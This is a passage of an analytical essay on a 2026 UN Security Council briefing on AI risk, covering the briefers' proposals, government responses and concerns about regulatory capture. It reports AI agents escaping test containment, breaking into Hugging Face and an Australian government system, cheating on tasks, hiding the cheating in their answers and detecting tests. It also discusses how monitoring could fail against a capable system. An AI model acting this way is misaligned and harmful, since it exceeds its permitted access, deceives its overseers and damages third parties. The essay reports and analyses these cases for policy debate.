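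Pajot distrusted the sudden agreement among the big companies, which in his words were now demanding a pause and regulation with one voice. He warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit themselves. Large companies can afford expensive safety tests and licences more easily than small ones. They may also prefer rules that are difficult for makers of open-weight models, who cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Examining whom a particular rule would burden is a better protection against capture than questioning companies' motives.

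On 16 September, António Guterres called for coordinated international action on AI risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026). In the days before world leaders gathered, he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The Center on International Cooperation, citing the UN, reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate that month, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

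Donald Trump opposed any slowdown in AI. The day before the Council met, he told the General Assembly that he was "not going to stifle growth" of a technology he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, The Jerusalem Post reported. He said the United States was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. He wanted the Department of Justice to watch AI closely as an alternative to restricting it.

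France's position was somewhere between these. According to 尚 and 谭, Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said that people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks had to keep pace with AI's capabilities. He asked countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Under this principle, development could go at any speed as long as safety research kept up. But there is no agreed way to measure how well people can control a model, so a government could accept the principle and still claim that its own companies already met it.

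France gave these dangers less attention at the international AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025, where the emphasis was on investment and public benefit. Amodei afterwards called the summit a missed opportunity. The summer's accidents are a plausible reason for the change, especially as Barrot describes Hugging Face as a Franco-American platform. But the meeting also gave France, which has no company as large as OpenAI, a leading role in a field that the United States and China dominate. Barrot's essay also goes beyond responding to a few accidents, presenting the meeting as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that will take time but is irreversible.

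### Do accidents in company tests threaten international peace?

The incidents do not amount to a threat to international peace and security if judged by their damage. The known damage was the loss of some internal data and credentials, and unauthorised access to several outside systems. When the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat in 2014, the disease had killed more than 2,000 people and was overwhelming the governments of three countries.

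But France did not need to show that the accidents were a threat of that kind, because the Council can hold a briefing without making any finding. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, a finding that a threat to the peace exists can lead to sanctions or the use of force. Article 34 sets a much lower bar, allowing the Council to look into any situation that might lead to friction between countries. Barrot's essay slightly blurs the distinction between a threat and a matter the Council may consider. It calls models that act outside their designers' limits a "very real" threat (*bien réelle*), then says in the next sentence that the risk is serious enough for the Council to consider, which is much easier to defend.

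Diplomats gave a more alarming explanation in private. A European diplomat told Reuters, in the preview that The Jerusalem Post carried, that the issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. That could happen if governments let software decide when to use force. But the summer's incidents are poor evidence of that risk, because the agents were trying to pass tests and had no weapons.

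An accident seems more likely to lead to conflict through a mistake about who was responsible. In the Australian case, an American company's software entered the computers of a government allied with the United States, and the prime minister responded by telling journalists about it. If the agent had got into a ministry in Beijing or Moscow, officials there might well have taken it for American espionage and retaliated before anyone at OpenAI noticed that something was missing. A state is not normally legally responsible for what a private company's software does, but a government that believes it is under attack may not consider this. The American and Chinese governments seem to have had a similar worry, since they were already discussing how to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

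Barrot also argued that governments know only about the incidents that someone has brought to their attention, and that it would be naive to think there were no others. He is probably right. Much of what was public by September had come from companies that chose to disclose it, and the agents' intrusions were hard to interpret even for the people who had the logs. However, this is a better argument for requiring companies to report accidents, which a national law could do, than for involving the Security Council.

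There is also the question of what the Council could add. Before any of the incidents, Security Council Report had asked in the subtitle of *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) whether the Council was "wired for purpose". Both companies in Barrot's account are American, so the US government is best placed to make them change their tests, and it can veto any Council resolution that would require them to. Members disagreed in their replies about how far the Council should go. France's case was good enough to justify a discussion, because there is a real risk that one government will mistake another country's runaway software for an attack, and the Council exists to prevent that sort of conflict. The case would be much stronger if an accident had already made one government suspect another, but neither of the accidents Barrot described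 had done so.

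## What did the briefers tell the Council, and should AI companies advise it?

Three of the four people who briefed the Council on 23 September ran companies that new AI rules would affect. The fourth, Yoshua Bengio, spoke first and warned members not to accept what those companies say about themselves.

### Yoshua Bengio: license the most capable systems

Bengio began with the summer's incidents. According to the text on his website, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He told the Council that a person who did these things would have committed crimes.

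He named the same three threats as in September 2025: catastrophic misuse (for example, by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control. He gave no figures and cited no studies. He responded to suspicions that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt by saying that many independent experts had validated the behaviour, but he did not name them. His claim is easy to believe for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the victim published its own timeline. It is harder to judge for events inside a laboratory, where outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to release.

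At another UN event during the General Assembly, Bengio explained more fully how he thinks loss of control happens. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report, lists his three conditions: a system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it act. Cybersecurity and human monitoring address only the third condition. Bengio thought they were necessary but would eventually fail against a capable enough system, which might persuade a person to help it.

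This explains why he asked the Council for more than better containment. Under his proposal, developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, and would need a licence, as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do. The check before training matters because the July intrusion began in an internal test, and a check only at release could have come too late. Since the model would not exist yet, the experts would probably have to judge the developer's plans and containment, along with results from smaller models, and their verdict would be much less certain than a drug regulator's.

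Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance. Insurers charge careless developers more, which gives developers a reason to be careful even if no official is watching. This could work for break-ins like July's, but it would work badly for the worst outcomes Bengio described, after which there might be nobody to compensate. Nuclear energy, one of his examples, had a milder version of this problem. Private insurers would not cover the largest possible losses when the industry began, so American law caps what plant operators must pay after an accident.

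He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to guarantee technical solutions that make AI safe by design. Without a common definition, a company can describe an escape as an anomaly in a test and not report it.

Much of Bengio's speech concerned blame. He told the Council that the AI race was "not a law of nature" and that the companies could already slow down, but that governments should not count on them to do so. His own description of a race that everyone loses fits the companies' view that none of them can safely stop alone. Like Altman and Amodei, he wanted international action, and he differed from them mainly on who was responsible for the race.

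### Sam Altman: common standards

Altman told the Council that he largely agreed with Bengio. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman saw two main dangers: people losing control of their own future, and AI leaving a small group with too much power. He did not list misuse, although some of his proposals would help against it.

As evidence of how fast AI was improving, he pointed to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to which OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution that month. He said progress might speed up considerably and called for extreme caution, according to an AFP report carried in Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the speech includes no explanation of how OpenAI's agents had got out in July, the subject on which he had the most to tell the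 Council.

Altman's most demanding statement was that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would stop frontier development, because no existing method could show that the risk is below 0.1%, let alone zero. He presumably meant something looser. It is also unclear from the reports who would decide whether a case was strong enough. Bengio wanted independent experts to decide, whereas Altman's rule could leave the decision to the company that wants to train the model.

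He also said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. If so, Bengio was right that a company can slow down alone. Outsiders will find such a slowdown hard to verify, since companies rarely publish the schedule they would otherwise have kept. That same week, according to a headline beside Newtalk's report, OpenAI added another model to its GPT-6 family and halved its price to win customers.

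Altman proposed that governments adopt common standards for measuring what a model can do, assessing its risks and keeping people in charge of it. If every country tested the same way, they could compare results and see who was complying. He also asked for fast, accurate incident reporting and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. For instance, if a model found a flaw in power grid software, the model's developer could privately warn the grid operators, who could fix it before attackers knew about it.

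Altman had been proposing international bodies all year. In February he suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he wanted a forum led by the United States. The day before the Council met, OpenAI published a proposal asking Washington to lead on technical standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). To the Council, Altman spoke of international cooperation and said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Neither Stanciuc's nor Xinhua's account of the speech mentions American leadership, which some members would certainly have objected to.

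### Dario Amodei: start with narrow agreements

Amodei, speaking by video, called AI the most important global security issue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, quotes him saying that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at Anthropic. He expected that another one or two years of progress, perhaps less, would lead to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning AI systems that together could do the work of a population of top experts.

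The two risks he raised were misuse, above all by terrorists building biological weapons, and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. He said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if handled badly. As an example of its benefits, he cited Anthropic's announcement that day that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, which might lead to a gene-editing method, though he described the finding as preliminary.

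Amodei made three proposals, according to Xinhua:

- Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
- Systems of evaluation and verification, so that states could assess frontier models and check that others were keeping their commitments.
- Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents serious enough to affect global security.

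The ban would be the easiest to agree on and might change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its members to develop or make such weapons by any means, and nearly every state has joined. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. A new agreement would mostly repeat the convention's ban unless it added something, such as a duty on each government to make developers test whether their models could help someone with biological weapons, and to block the release of models that fail. Still, diplomats tend to find the next agreement easier after working out a small one, and this may be why Amodei asked the Council to start there.

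Verification is much harder. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but a model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours. A test shows only how the model responded to that tester's questions, so an unskilled tester can miss a dangerous ability. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Governments would hesitate to let a rival examine a model that they regard as a national asset. Of the briefers' proposals, verification would probably need the most research before diplomats could write it into a treaty.

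Like Altman, Amodei promised to slow down. He said Anthropic would do so as much as necessary to make sure that every successive technology "that we release is actually safe". Limiting the promise to released technology weakens it, because the four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems all happened during tests. Amodei did say that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and publishes reports on the risks.

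### Clément Delangue: spread the technology more widely

Delangue disagreed with the other three about the main danger. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it’s asymmetry of powerful AI." He meant that attackers could have better AI than defenders, a few companies better AI than everyone else, and a few countries better AI than the rest of the world.

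His evidence was the attack on his own company. Hugging Face's security team had tried to respond to the intrusion with closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service. The models' safeguards blocked the team because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. A request to analyse malicious code looks much the same coming from either. The team then used a version of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that the chipmaker Nvidia had adapted. Hugging Face could run this model without anyone's permission.

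Delangue concluded that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself", and added that open tools were cheaper and better for privacy. The story shows that a closed model can fail a legitimate user in an emergency, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers, who can also run GLM 5.2 without permission. Which side gains more depends on who uses the model better. A company full of AI engineers is an unusually well-prepared defender, and a hospital with two IT staff might gain less. Developers of closed models could address part of the complaint by checking the identity of security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted model.

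Delangue's most concrete request was the compulsory sharing of full agent traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent read, wrote and did, which lets outsiders work out what happened without relying on the developer's summary. He said that Hugging Face had been the first company to disclose an attack by autonomous agents, although similar incidents had occurred months earlier inside frontier laboratories. However, the trace of a successful break-in also shows how to repeat it. Any rule would need to allow time for repairs and the removal of passwords and personal data.

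Delangue also argued that describing AI in human terms or with images from science fiction alarms the public, and that alarm leads to poor decisions. Bengio had told the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent". Both could be right, since people can describe a real danger badly, but the two would give a government quite different advice about how quickly to legislate.

### How the proposals compare

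| Briefer | Who would act | What someone would check | What would be binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Governments that issue licences, with independent experts judging the evidence | Whether a system is safe to train and to deploy; all security incidents | Licences, liability insurance and incident reporting |
| Altman | Governments, developers and technical experts working to shared standards | Capabilities, risks and human oversight | Unclear; countries could verify compliance, but he named no penalty |
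| Amodei | States, by agreement with one another | Misuse and loss-of-control risks; whether states keep their commitments | A ban on using AI for biological weapons; unclear for the testing standards |
| Delangue | Companies, which would disclose more to the public | Full traces of what agents did | Sharing the traces; he did not say who would enforce it |

All four wanted better information about incidents, and this was the most promising area of agreement. A case from that summer was a good argument for it. According to a headline in The News International, Australia did not learn that an OpenAI agent had got into a government system until months after it happened.

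But they had different audiences in mind. Amodei's notifications would go to other countries and cover only incidents that matter for global security. Altman's secure channels would carry warnings to people who could fix a problem. Delangue wanted the wider community to see the full record. A single system could serve all these purposes by sending a quick private warning and publishing a report later, much as software companies already handle security flaws. Someone would still have to settle Bengio's question of what counts as an incident.

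The larger difference was that Bengio's plan would bar a developer from training a frontier model until someone outside the company had accepted its evidence. None of the chief executives asked for this, as far as the reports show. Altman came closest, proposing a similar standard of proof but no outside judge.

### Should companies advise on rules for themselves?

Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes the Associated Press on how odd the occasion was: the heads of AI firms had pleaded with the UN to save the world by "somehow regulating" the technology they were designing. Governments often consult an industry before regulating it, but they usually hear from other people as well. The balance at the Council changed within a year. CADE recorded that the previous year's briefers were the Secretary-General and two academics, whereas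 three of the four in 2026 came from companies.

Pajot, the French researcher who blamed OpenAI's security settings for the July intrusion, made the fullest case for being suspicious of AI companies. He treats the industry's stories of catastrophe as partly strategic, and links its calls for regulation to control of the market. The economist George Stigler described the worry behind the term "regulatory capture" in 1971. He argued that industries often seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit, because a rule matters far more to the companies it covers than to any one member of the public. AI adds a second reason: few people outside the companies understand the technology well enough to argue over the details.

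Altman's July proposal shows how a safety measure can also serve AI companies' commercial interests. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a body that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Controlling access this way could reduce misuse. It would also let countries buy American AI by joining the body, which would give them less reason to use a Chinese model.

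Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), from a French site that favours open-source software, makes the stronger accusation that makers of closed models use the threat of catastrophe to demand rules that would prohibit open code. The speeches do not support this. Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support both open and closed developers, and no report describes Amodei asking for a ban on open models. But a rule can shut out small competitors without mentioning them. If a required set of tests cost 10 million dollars, a company spending billions could easily afford it, while a start-up with 20 million might give up. A threshold that exempts less capable models, or public money for testing, would protect smaller companies.

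Bengio, who had no AI product to sell, made the proposal most likely to exclude rivals. Licences and compulsory insurance are expensive, and a maker of open-weight models might be unable to get either. Licensing could still be a good idea. Aviation has few manufacturers partly because its safety rules are strict, and passengers are better off for those rules. Amodei's common tests would cost Anthropic relatively little, because it already runs similar tests. Delangue's compulsory traces would mostly burden the companies that build frontier agents, while rules written out of fear could hurt the open models that his platform hosts.

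Delangue had another interest. Two days after the meeting, Goodtech described Hugging Face as now owned by Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models. Every organisation that runs an open model itself is a possible Nvidia customer. Delangue may still be right about asymmetry, but Council members should have known about the connection when they heard his argument.

Addressing the Security Council is also valuable publicity for a company that wants governments to see it as responsible and its technology as powerful. Altman cited a mathematical breakthrough and Amodei a biological one announced that day, and both examples served as evidence and as advertising. Bengio answered the "marketing stunt" theory by saying that the behaviour is well documented, which addresses whether the danger is real but not whether the Council should give companies a platform. The July incident, however, embarrassed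 OpenAI, and Altman had to appear on the same programme as the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Barrot wrote that he had decided to *convoquer* the executives, a verb closer to "summon" than to "invite".

The best reason for the Council to hear from AI companies is that they hold the evidence. OpenAI has the records of what its agents did before they reached Hugging Face, and only Anthropic can say how much of its code Claude writes. Jack Clark told the Council in 2023 that companies would always know more than governments until there were standards for testing. This is a good argument for questioning companies but a weaker one for asking them which rules they want, because knowing how a system failed does not give anyone a better claim to decide how much risk other people should accept.

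In air accident investigations, the manufacturer advises but does not write the findings. The authorities of the country where the aircraft crashed normally lead the inquiry, and the manufacturer's engineers help because no one else knows the machine so well. Guterres made the same comparison when he told the Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked for "credible and independent oversight" of AI.

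A Council briefing is not much like an inquiry, because speakers choose their topics, members mostly read prepared statements, and nobody testifies under oath. So Altman gave the Council advice, when it would have gained more from an account of what happened in July. The Council could have requested that account in the concept note, or asked OpenAI to give its records to the Scientific Panel before the meeting.

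Defenders of the meeting can also point out that Bengio, who spoke first, was independent of the companies and criticised them in front of their representatives. But he was not neutral, because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, which is one of the things he asked the Council to support. Yann LeCun told the Council in 2024 that he doubted loss of control was imminent, but no scientist with that view spoke this time. Delangue came closest to dissenting. His speech is also the best evidence against treating the companies as a single lobby, since he attacked closed models in front of the two best-known companies that sell them.

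On balance, the Council was right to hear the companies, and its main mistake was what it asked of them. The risk of capture is fairly small in the Council, which has no AI rules to write, but it will be greater in the technical committees that draft testing standards. Company employees may be the only people there who can follow the discussion, and no reporters attend.

### What a Chinese developer could have added

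Delangue's central example depended on a Chinese model, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in August, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). The Council heard a case for open-weight AI from Hugging Face, which distributes these models, but nobody who had built a Chinese model was there to discuss them.

The difference matters because developers make the important safety decisions before a model reaches Delangue's site. They decide which dangerous abilities to test for, what material to leave out of the training data, and whether a bad test result would be enough to keep the model private. DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai could have told the Council how they make that decision and whether they had ever held a model back.

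Several of the proposals also fit open-weight models badly, and a developer of such models would probably have pointed this out. Altman wanted strong evidence that a system could be monitored, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot see what its users do. Delangue's own rule on traces has a similar gap, because when an agent runs on a stranger's computer, only that stranger has the trace, and a criminal will not share it. Bengio's insurance rule would require a court to decide whether the original developer is liable for a copy after someone has removed its safeguards. Amodei's common tests could work if testers ran them before the weights were published and also tried to remove the safeguards, as a determined user would.

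China's ambassador asked for more open-source cooperation and for public oversight of technology companies, The News International reported. A government can state a policy on open models, but it is less able to explain what a particular laboratory found in its tests. A Chinese executive might not have explained it either. A DeepSeek speaker would have had the company's products to defend, and perhaps the Chinese government's position, so the objections to Altman and Amodei as advisers would have applied here too. But members could at least have asked why a company would publish a model it can never recall, and heard the answer on the record from someone who had made that choice.

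## How did governments answer?

According to The News International, most of the diplomats who replied to the briefers accepted that AI was dangerous but disagreed about what to do. Neither that newspaper nor Xinhua reports any member endorsing Bengio's plan to license frontier models. France wanted countries to write common rules at the UN, while the United States wanted no international controls. China was closer to France and Russia was in practice closer to the United States, an unusual split for these four in the Council.

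### The United States: dialogue without governance

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. His warning covered dialogue "in this forum and in others", not just the Security Council.

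The summer's accidents had not changed the American position. Kratsios had also spoken at the Council's debate in September 2025, where he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The position had changed earlier, with the change of president, as Joe Biden's government had convened the Council's 2024 meeting on AI.

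Kratsios also told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, 尚 and 谭 reported. As far as the reports show, none of the briefers had asked for a temporary halt by all developers. Bengio's licences would stop only developers that could not show their systems were safe, and Altman and Amodei had promised to slow down when safety required it. A government could therefore reject a pause and still agree to common tests or incident reports.

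Whether the United States could accept those depends on what Kratsios meant by "governance". He evidently did not mean every arrangement between governments. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026), published by Tech Policy Press, reported that Trump and Xi agreed later that week on a channel for discussing serious AI incidents. The United States seems to object much more to international bodies with authority over American companies than to deals it negotiates itself.

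Trump had set out the policy at the General Assembly the day before, rejecting any attempt to build a "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He cited economic growth and the American lead over China. According to Reuters, he has argued that the United States needs no new regulations specific to AI. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), a column for the news site Semafor, quotes his call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

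The case for this view is reasonable even apart from the race. Laws on hacking, fraud and defective products already apply to companies that use AI, and a detailed rule about today's models could be out of date within a year. But the Hugging Face intrusion weakens the argument that existing law is enough. If Marcus Hutchins read hacking law correctly, perhaps nobody committed a crime. Hugging Face could still try to sue for its losses, which would give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but nobody outside the company would have to check its precautions before the next test.

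The American delegation also renamed AI. Trump told the Assembly that AI would officially be called "Super Intelligence" from then on, and Kratsios spoke to the Council of "superintelligence, formerly known as AI". Researchers normally reserve that word for a system that would far outperform the best people at nearly everything, the kind Bengio most wants to regulate. If the United States uses it for all AI, diplomats will need a new term to draft rules about such systems.

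### China and Russia

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to cooperate and to "attach equal importance to development and security", according to Hendrix. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover both a model that escapes its developer and a rival state that uses AI as a weapon. Fu's reasons were largely about power. The News International reported that he warned against major powers using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and said AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity" and not become a game for rich countries.

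According to Hendrix, much of his speech was about how China aims to promote collaboration and invest in AI in other regions. This appeals to governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. It also suits Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are already popular abroad.

*Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is a weaker position than volunteering for inspection. China already regulates AI at home and has proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, so supporting global governance is consistent with its existing positions. But Fu's principle of giving development and security equal weight does not settle what to do when they conflict. If a Chinese laboratory had a model that would help both farmers and hackers, the principle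 could justify releasing it or holding it back.

China and the United States may also have been closer on a pause than their speeches suggest. The accounts of Fu's speech contain nothing like Zhang Jun's 2023 remark about a pause button, and Chinese state media had been hostile to calls for a slowdown. The accounts are short, so Fu may have said more, but neither government appears to have offered to slow down its leading AI companies.

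Russia sent its deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin. He said that reducing the risks of AI meant, first of all, ensuring human control over what it does, according to 尚 and 谭. He then attached three conditions, each of which would limit what the UN could do:

- States should decide on the controls at national level, which leaves no role for an international inspector or licensing body.
- Dialogue should be inclusive and rest on consensus, which in UN practice gives any single participant a way to hold up the result.
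- Talks should be between governments, so companies and independent scientists could advise but not negotiate.

The last condition was pointed, because the meeting had opened with three chief executives and a professor. Russia has a practical reason for all of this, since it has no AI company close to the American or Chinese leaders. A country in that position can expect others to write the rules, and consensus is its best protection. The United States similarly prefers national control, but because it is ahead and does not want others to hold it back.

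### Britain and France

Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, told the Council that governments must ensure AI is safe, make AI companies transparent and get better at guarding against accidents. According to 尚 and 谭, he argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only after regulating it. This contradicts Trump, who treats regulation as something that slows growth. Each view can be true of different rules. Airlines would sell fewer tickets if nobody inspected aircraft, but a badly written rule can keep a useful product off the market for years.

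The summary of Miliband's speech does not make clear whether he wanted a treaty or better national laws. Britain had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington. That week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a partnership with the United States on AI in defence, according to Hendrix.

France gave the clearest support for international rules. Barrot wanted countries to write them within the UN so that human control would keep up with AI's capabilities. At the General Assembly, President Emmanuel Macron instead called for a "coalition of the independents", in which countries would pool computing power and build a shared open-source frontier model. He urged states not to become "vassals" of either superpower.

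The two French proposals are hard to reconcile. Macron's coalition would add another frontier developer to a race that Barrot thought was already moving too fast, and it would publish a model that nobody could later withdraw. A defender of France could answer that countries with no model of their own have little say over the rules, or that a publicly funded laboratory would face less pressure to cut corners. Even so, the coalition's members would have to decide whether to withhold the model if it failed a safety test.

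### Access and who decides

Of the ten elected members, Pakistan received the fullest coverage, mostly in its own press. Its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said human judgement must come first in the design and development of AI as well as its use. He also said people should control the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). This is close to what Bengio wanted.

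But Dar also warned that efforts to pace frontier AI development should not become a new form of gatekeeping. If a few countries set the pace and restrict everyone else, he said, existing divides would get worse and safety could turn into "technological exclusion". For example, if governments required permission to train models above a certain capability, countries whose companies had already reached that level would keep their lead, while the rest would need approval from a system they had not designed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan never joined, similarly lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them.

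Dar told the Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted open forums under the UN in which every country could take part, and he mentioned that Pakistan was a founding member of China's proposed organisation. His argument about fairness is good, but it is weaker as a plan for controlling frontier models, because a forum of 193 states could take years to agree on a test that the companies' new models would make obsolete in months.

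He also raised the military risks of AI, which the briefers had mostly not discussed. Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that he asked for restraint and confidence-building measures because of the risks of miscalculation and "compressed decision-making". Decision-making is compressed when software shortens the time between a warning and a response. A commander who has two minutes instead of twenty probably can't telephone someone to ask whether a radar signal is real. For Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and borders a nuclear-armed rival, this is a more immediate danger than a model escaping from a laboratory in California.

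Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, was more concerned that the Council might do too little. He said it could not wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, and he warned against both over-regulation and under-regulation, especially for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The News International reported this speech, but its article may have mixed in another UN event. It also describes remarks at the session by an actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and a UN envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and other accounts list neither among the invited speakers. Brown's remarks very likely do come from this meeting, since they were about the Council's own powers.

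Several governments outside the Council made similar points about access at the General Assembly that week. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want today's digital divide to become an AI divide. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's "technological future to paranoia", Hendrix reported. These governments see a safety rule that keeps them from using or building AI as a harm in itself, and they would want evidence of the danger before accepting such a rule.

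### Three separate disputes

The speeches mixed three questions: how serious the risk is, whether the rules should be international, and whether the Security Council should deal with them. A government can consider the risk serious but oppose both international rules and a role for the Council. The table gives the positions of the seven members whose speeches the main press accounts describe. Where those accounts don't include a member's position on the Council's role, the table uses what the same government did or argued at earlier meetings.

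| Government | Is the risk serious? | Should rules be international? | Is the Council the right body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not serious enough for a pause or new AI laws | No | For discussion only |
| China | Yes, but development matters equally | Yes, within the UN | Unclear; it hosted an informal Council meeting on the subject in 2021 |
| Russia | Yes, so people must keep control | No; states should set controls themselves | Probably not; in 2024 it opposed treating AI as a separate Council subject |
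| United Kingdom | Yes, including accidents | Unclear; it wants regulation and transparency | Probably, at least for discussion; it called the first formal meeting in 2023 |
| France | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, written together at the UN | Yes, at least as a place to start |
| Pakistan | Yes, especially in war | Yes, if every country has a say | For military risks; wider questions belong in universal forums |
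| Liberia | Yes | It wants some regulation; at what level is unclear | Yes |

The governments that answered yes to the first question did not all have the same risk in mind. Barrot was thinking of models that act outside their limits, Dar of wars that start by mistake, and Fu partly of domination by another country. Their agreement that AI is dangerous is therefore weak evidence of which rule they would support. A test for loss of control would do nothing about digital domination by another country, and might strengthen it if American companies designed the test.

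The second question divided the permanent members most clearly. Reuters described the United States and China as split over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Gold thought the White House and its allies were isolated in insisting that AI development speed up without governments setting ground rules. That seems fair for rules in general, since even Lepkin wanted states to impose controls, but less so for international rules, where Russia's position has much the same practical effect as America's. At the General Assembly, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further than both countries and objected to any state control over AI.

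### Is the Security Council the right body?

Brown gave the broadest argument for the Council's involvement. He said any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". But this would also cover oil, steel and satellites, which the Council usually deals with only when they play a part in a particular conflict, as when it restricts a country's oil trade through sanctions. France's case was narrower and easier to defend, because it rested on dangerous weapons knowledge and on models that had already broken into other people's computers.

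Dar's side objects that the Council's fifteen member governments would be deciding for everyone else, much the same point that Brazil and Ghana made in 2023. The objection is strongest for questions that have little to do with war, such as access, jobs and the testing of ordinary commercial models. It is weaker for military uses, which Dar himself raised at the Council. Pakistan raised them there again in November, when it asked for guardrails against an AI arms race, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

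*Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation's September paper on the Council and AI, also details a practical objection. The Council was built to respond to actors it can identify and conduct it can attribute to them. When it imposes sanctions, it names people, companies or armed groups. AI makes it harder to find out who did what. In the Australian case, Reuters reported, the OpenAI agent got into the government website in June, and the prime minister told the public in late September. If the Council had needed to respond to a hostile attack of that kind, it might have spent the summer without knowing whom to blame.

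The paper also argues that nobody has properly worked out when an AI-related event would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. An AI system that shut down a country's hospitals might qualify, but members would have to decide whether it mattered that no government had intended the attack. Without some answer in advance, they would have to argue about the principle during the emergency.

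The paper's remedies are modest, and none requires a new body. The Council could hold regular briefings on AI, include AI in its reports on particular countries, and ask its existing expert groups to look for violations that involve the technology. For example, a panel that monitors an arms embargo could report on smuggled drones that choose their own targets. But the permanent members that are developing military AI will probably resist any regulation of it, according to the paper.

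These remedies would do little about frontier models in company laboratories, which were the subject of the French meeting. Setting good safety tests takes engineers, access to the models and frequent revision, and the Council has none of these. The Council is better placed to deal with the consequences of a failure, for instance by giving two governments somewhere to talk after an attack by a runaway AI agent, which would be a useful role but a smaller one than France had in mind.

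### No agreed text, and the veto

The meeting seems to have ended without a resolution or a statement. Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions one, though a text on AI safety agreed to by both the United States and China would have been bigger news than any of the speeches. It is unclear whether France circulated a draft. Agreement would probably have been difficult, because new language on technology had already caused trouble in that month's terrorism statement, even though members have decades of agreed wording on terrorism to copy.

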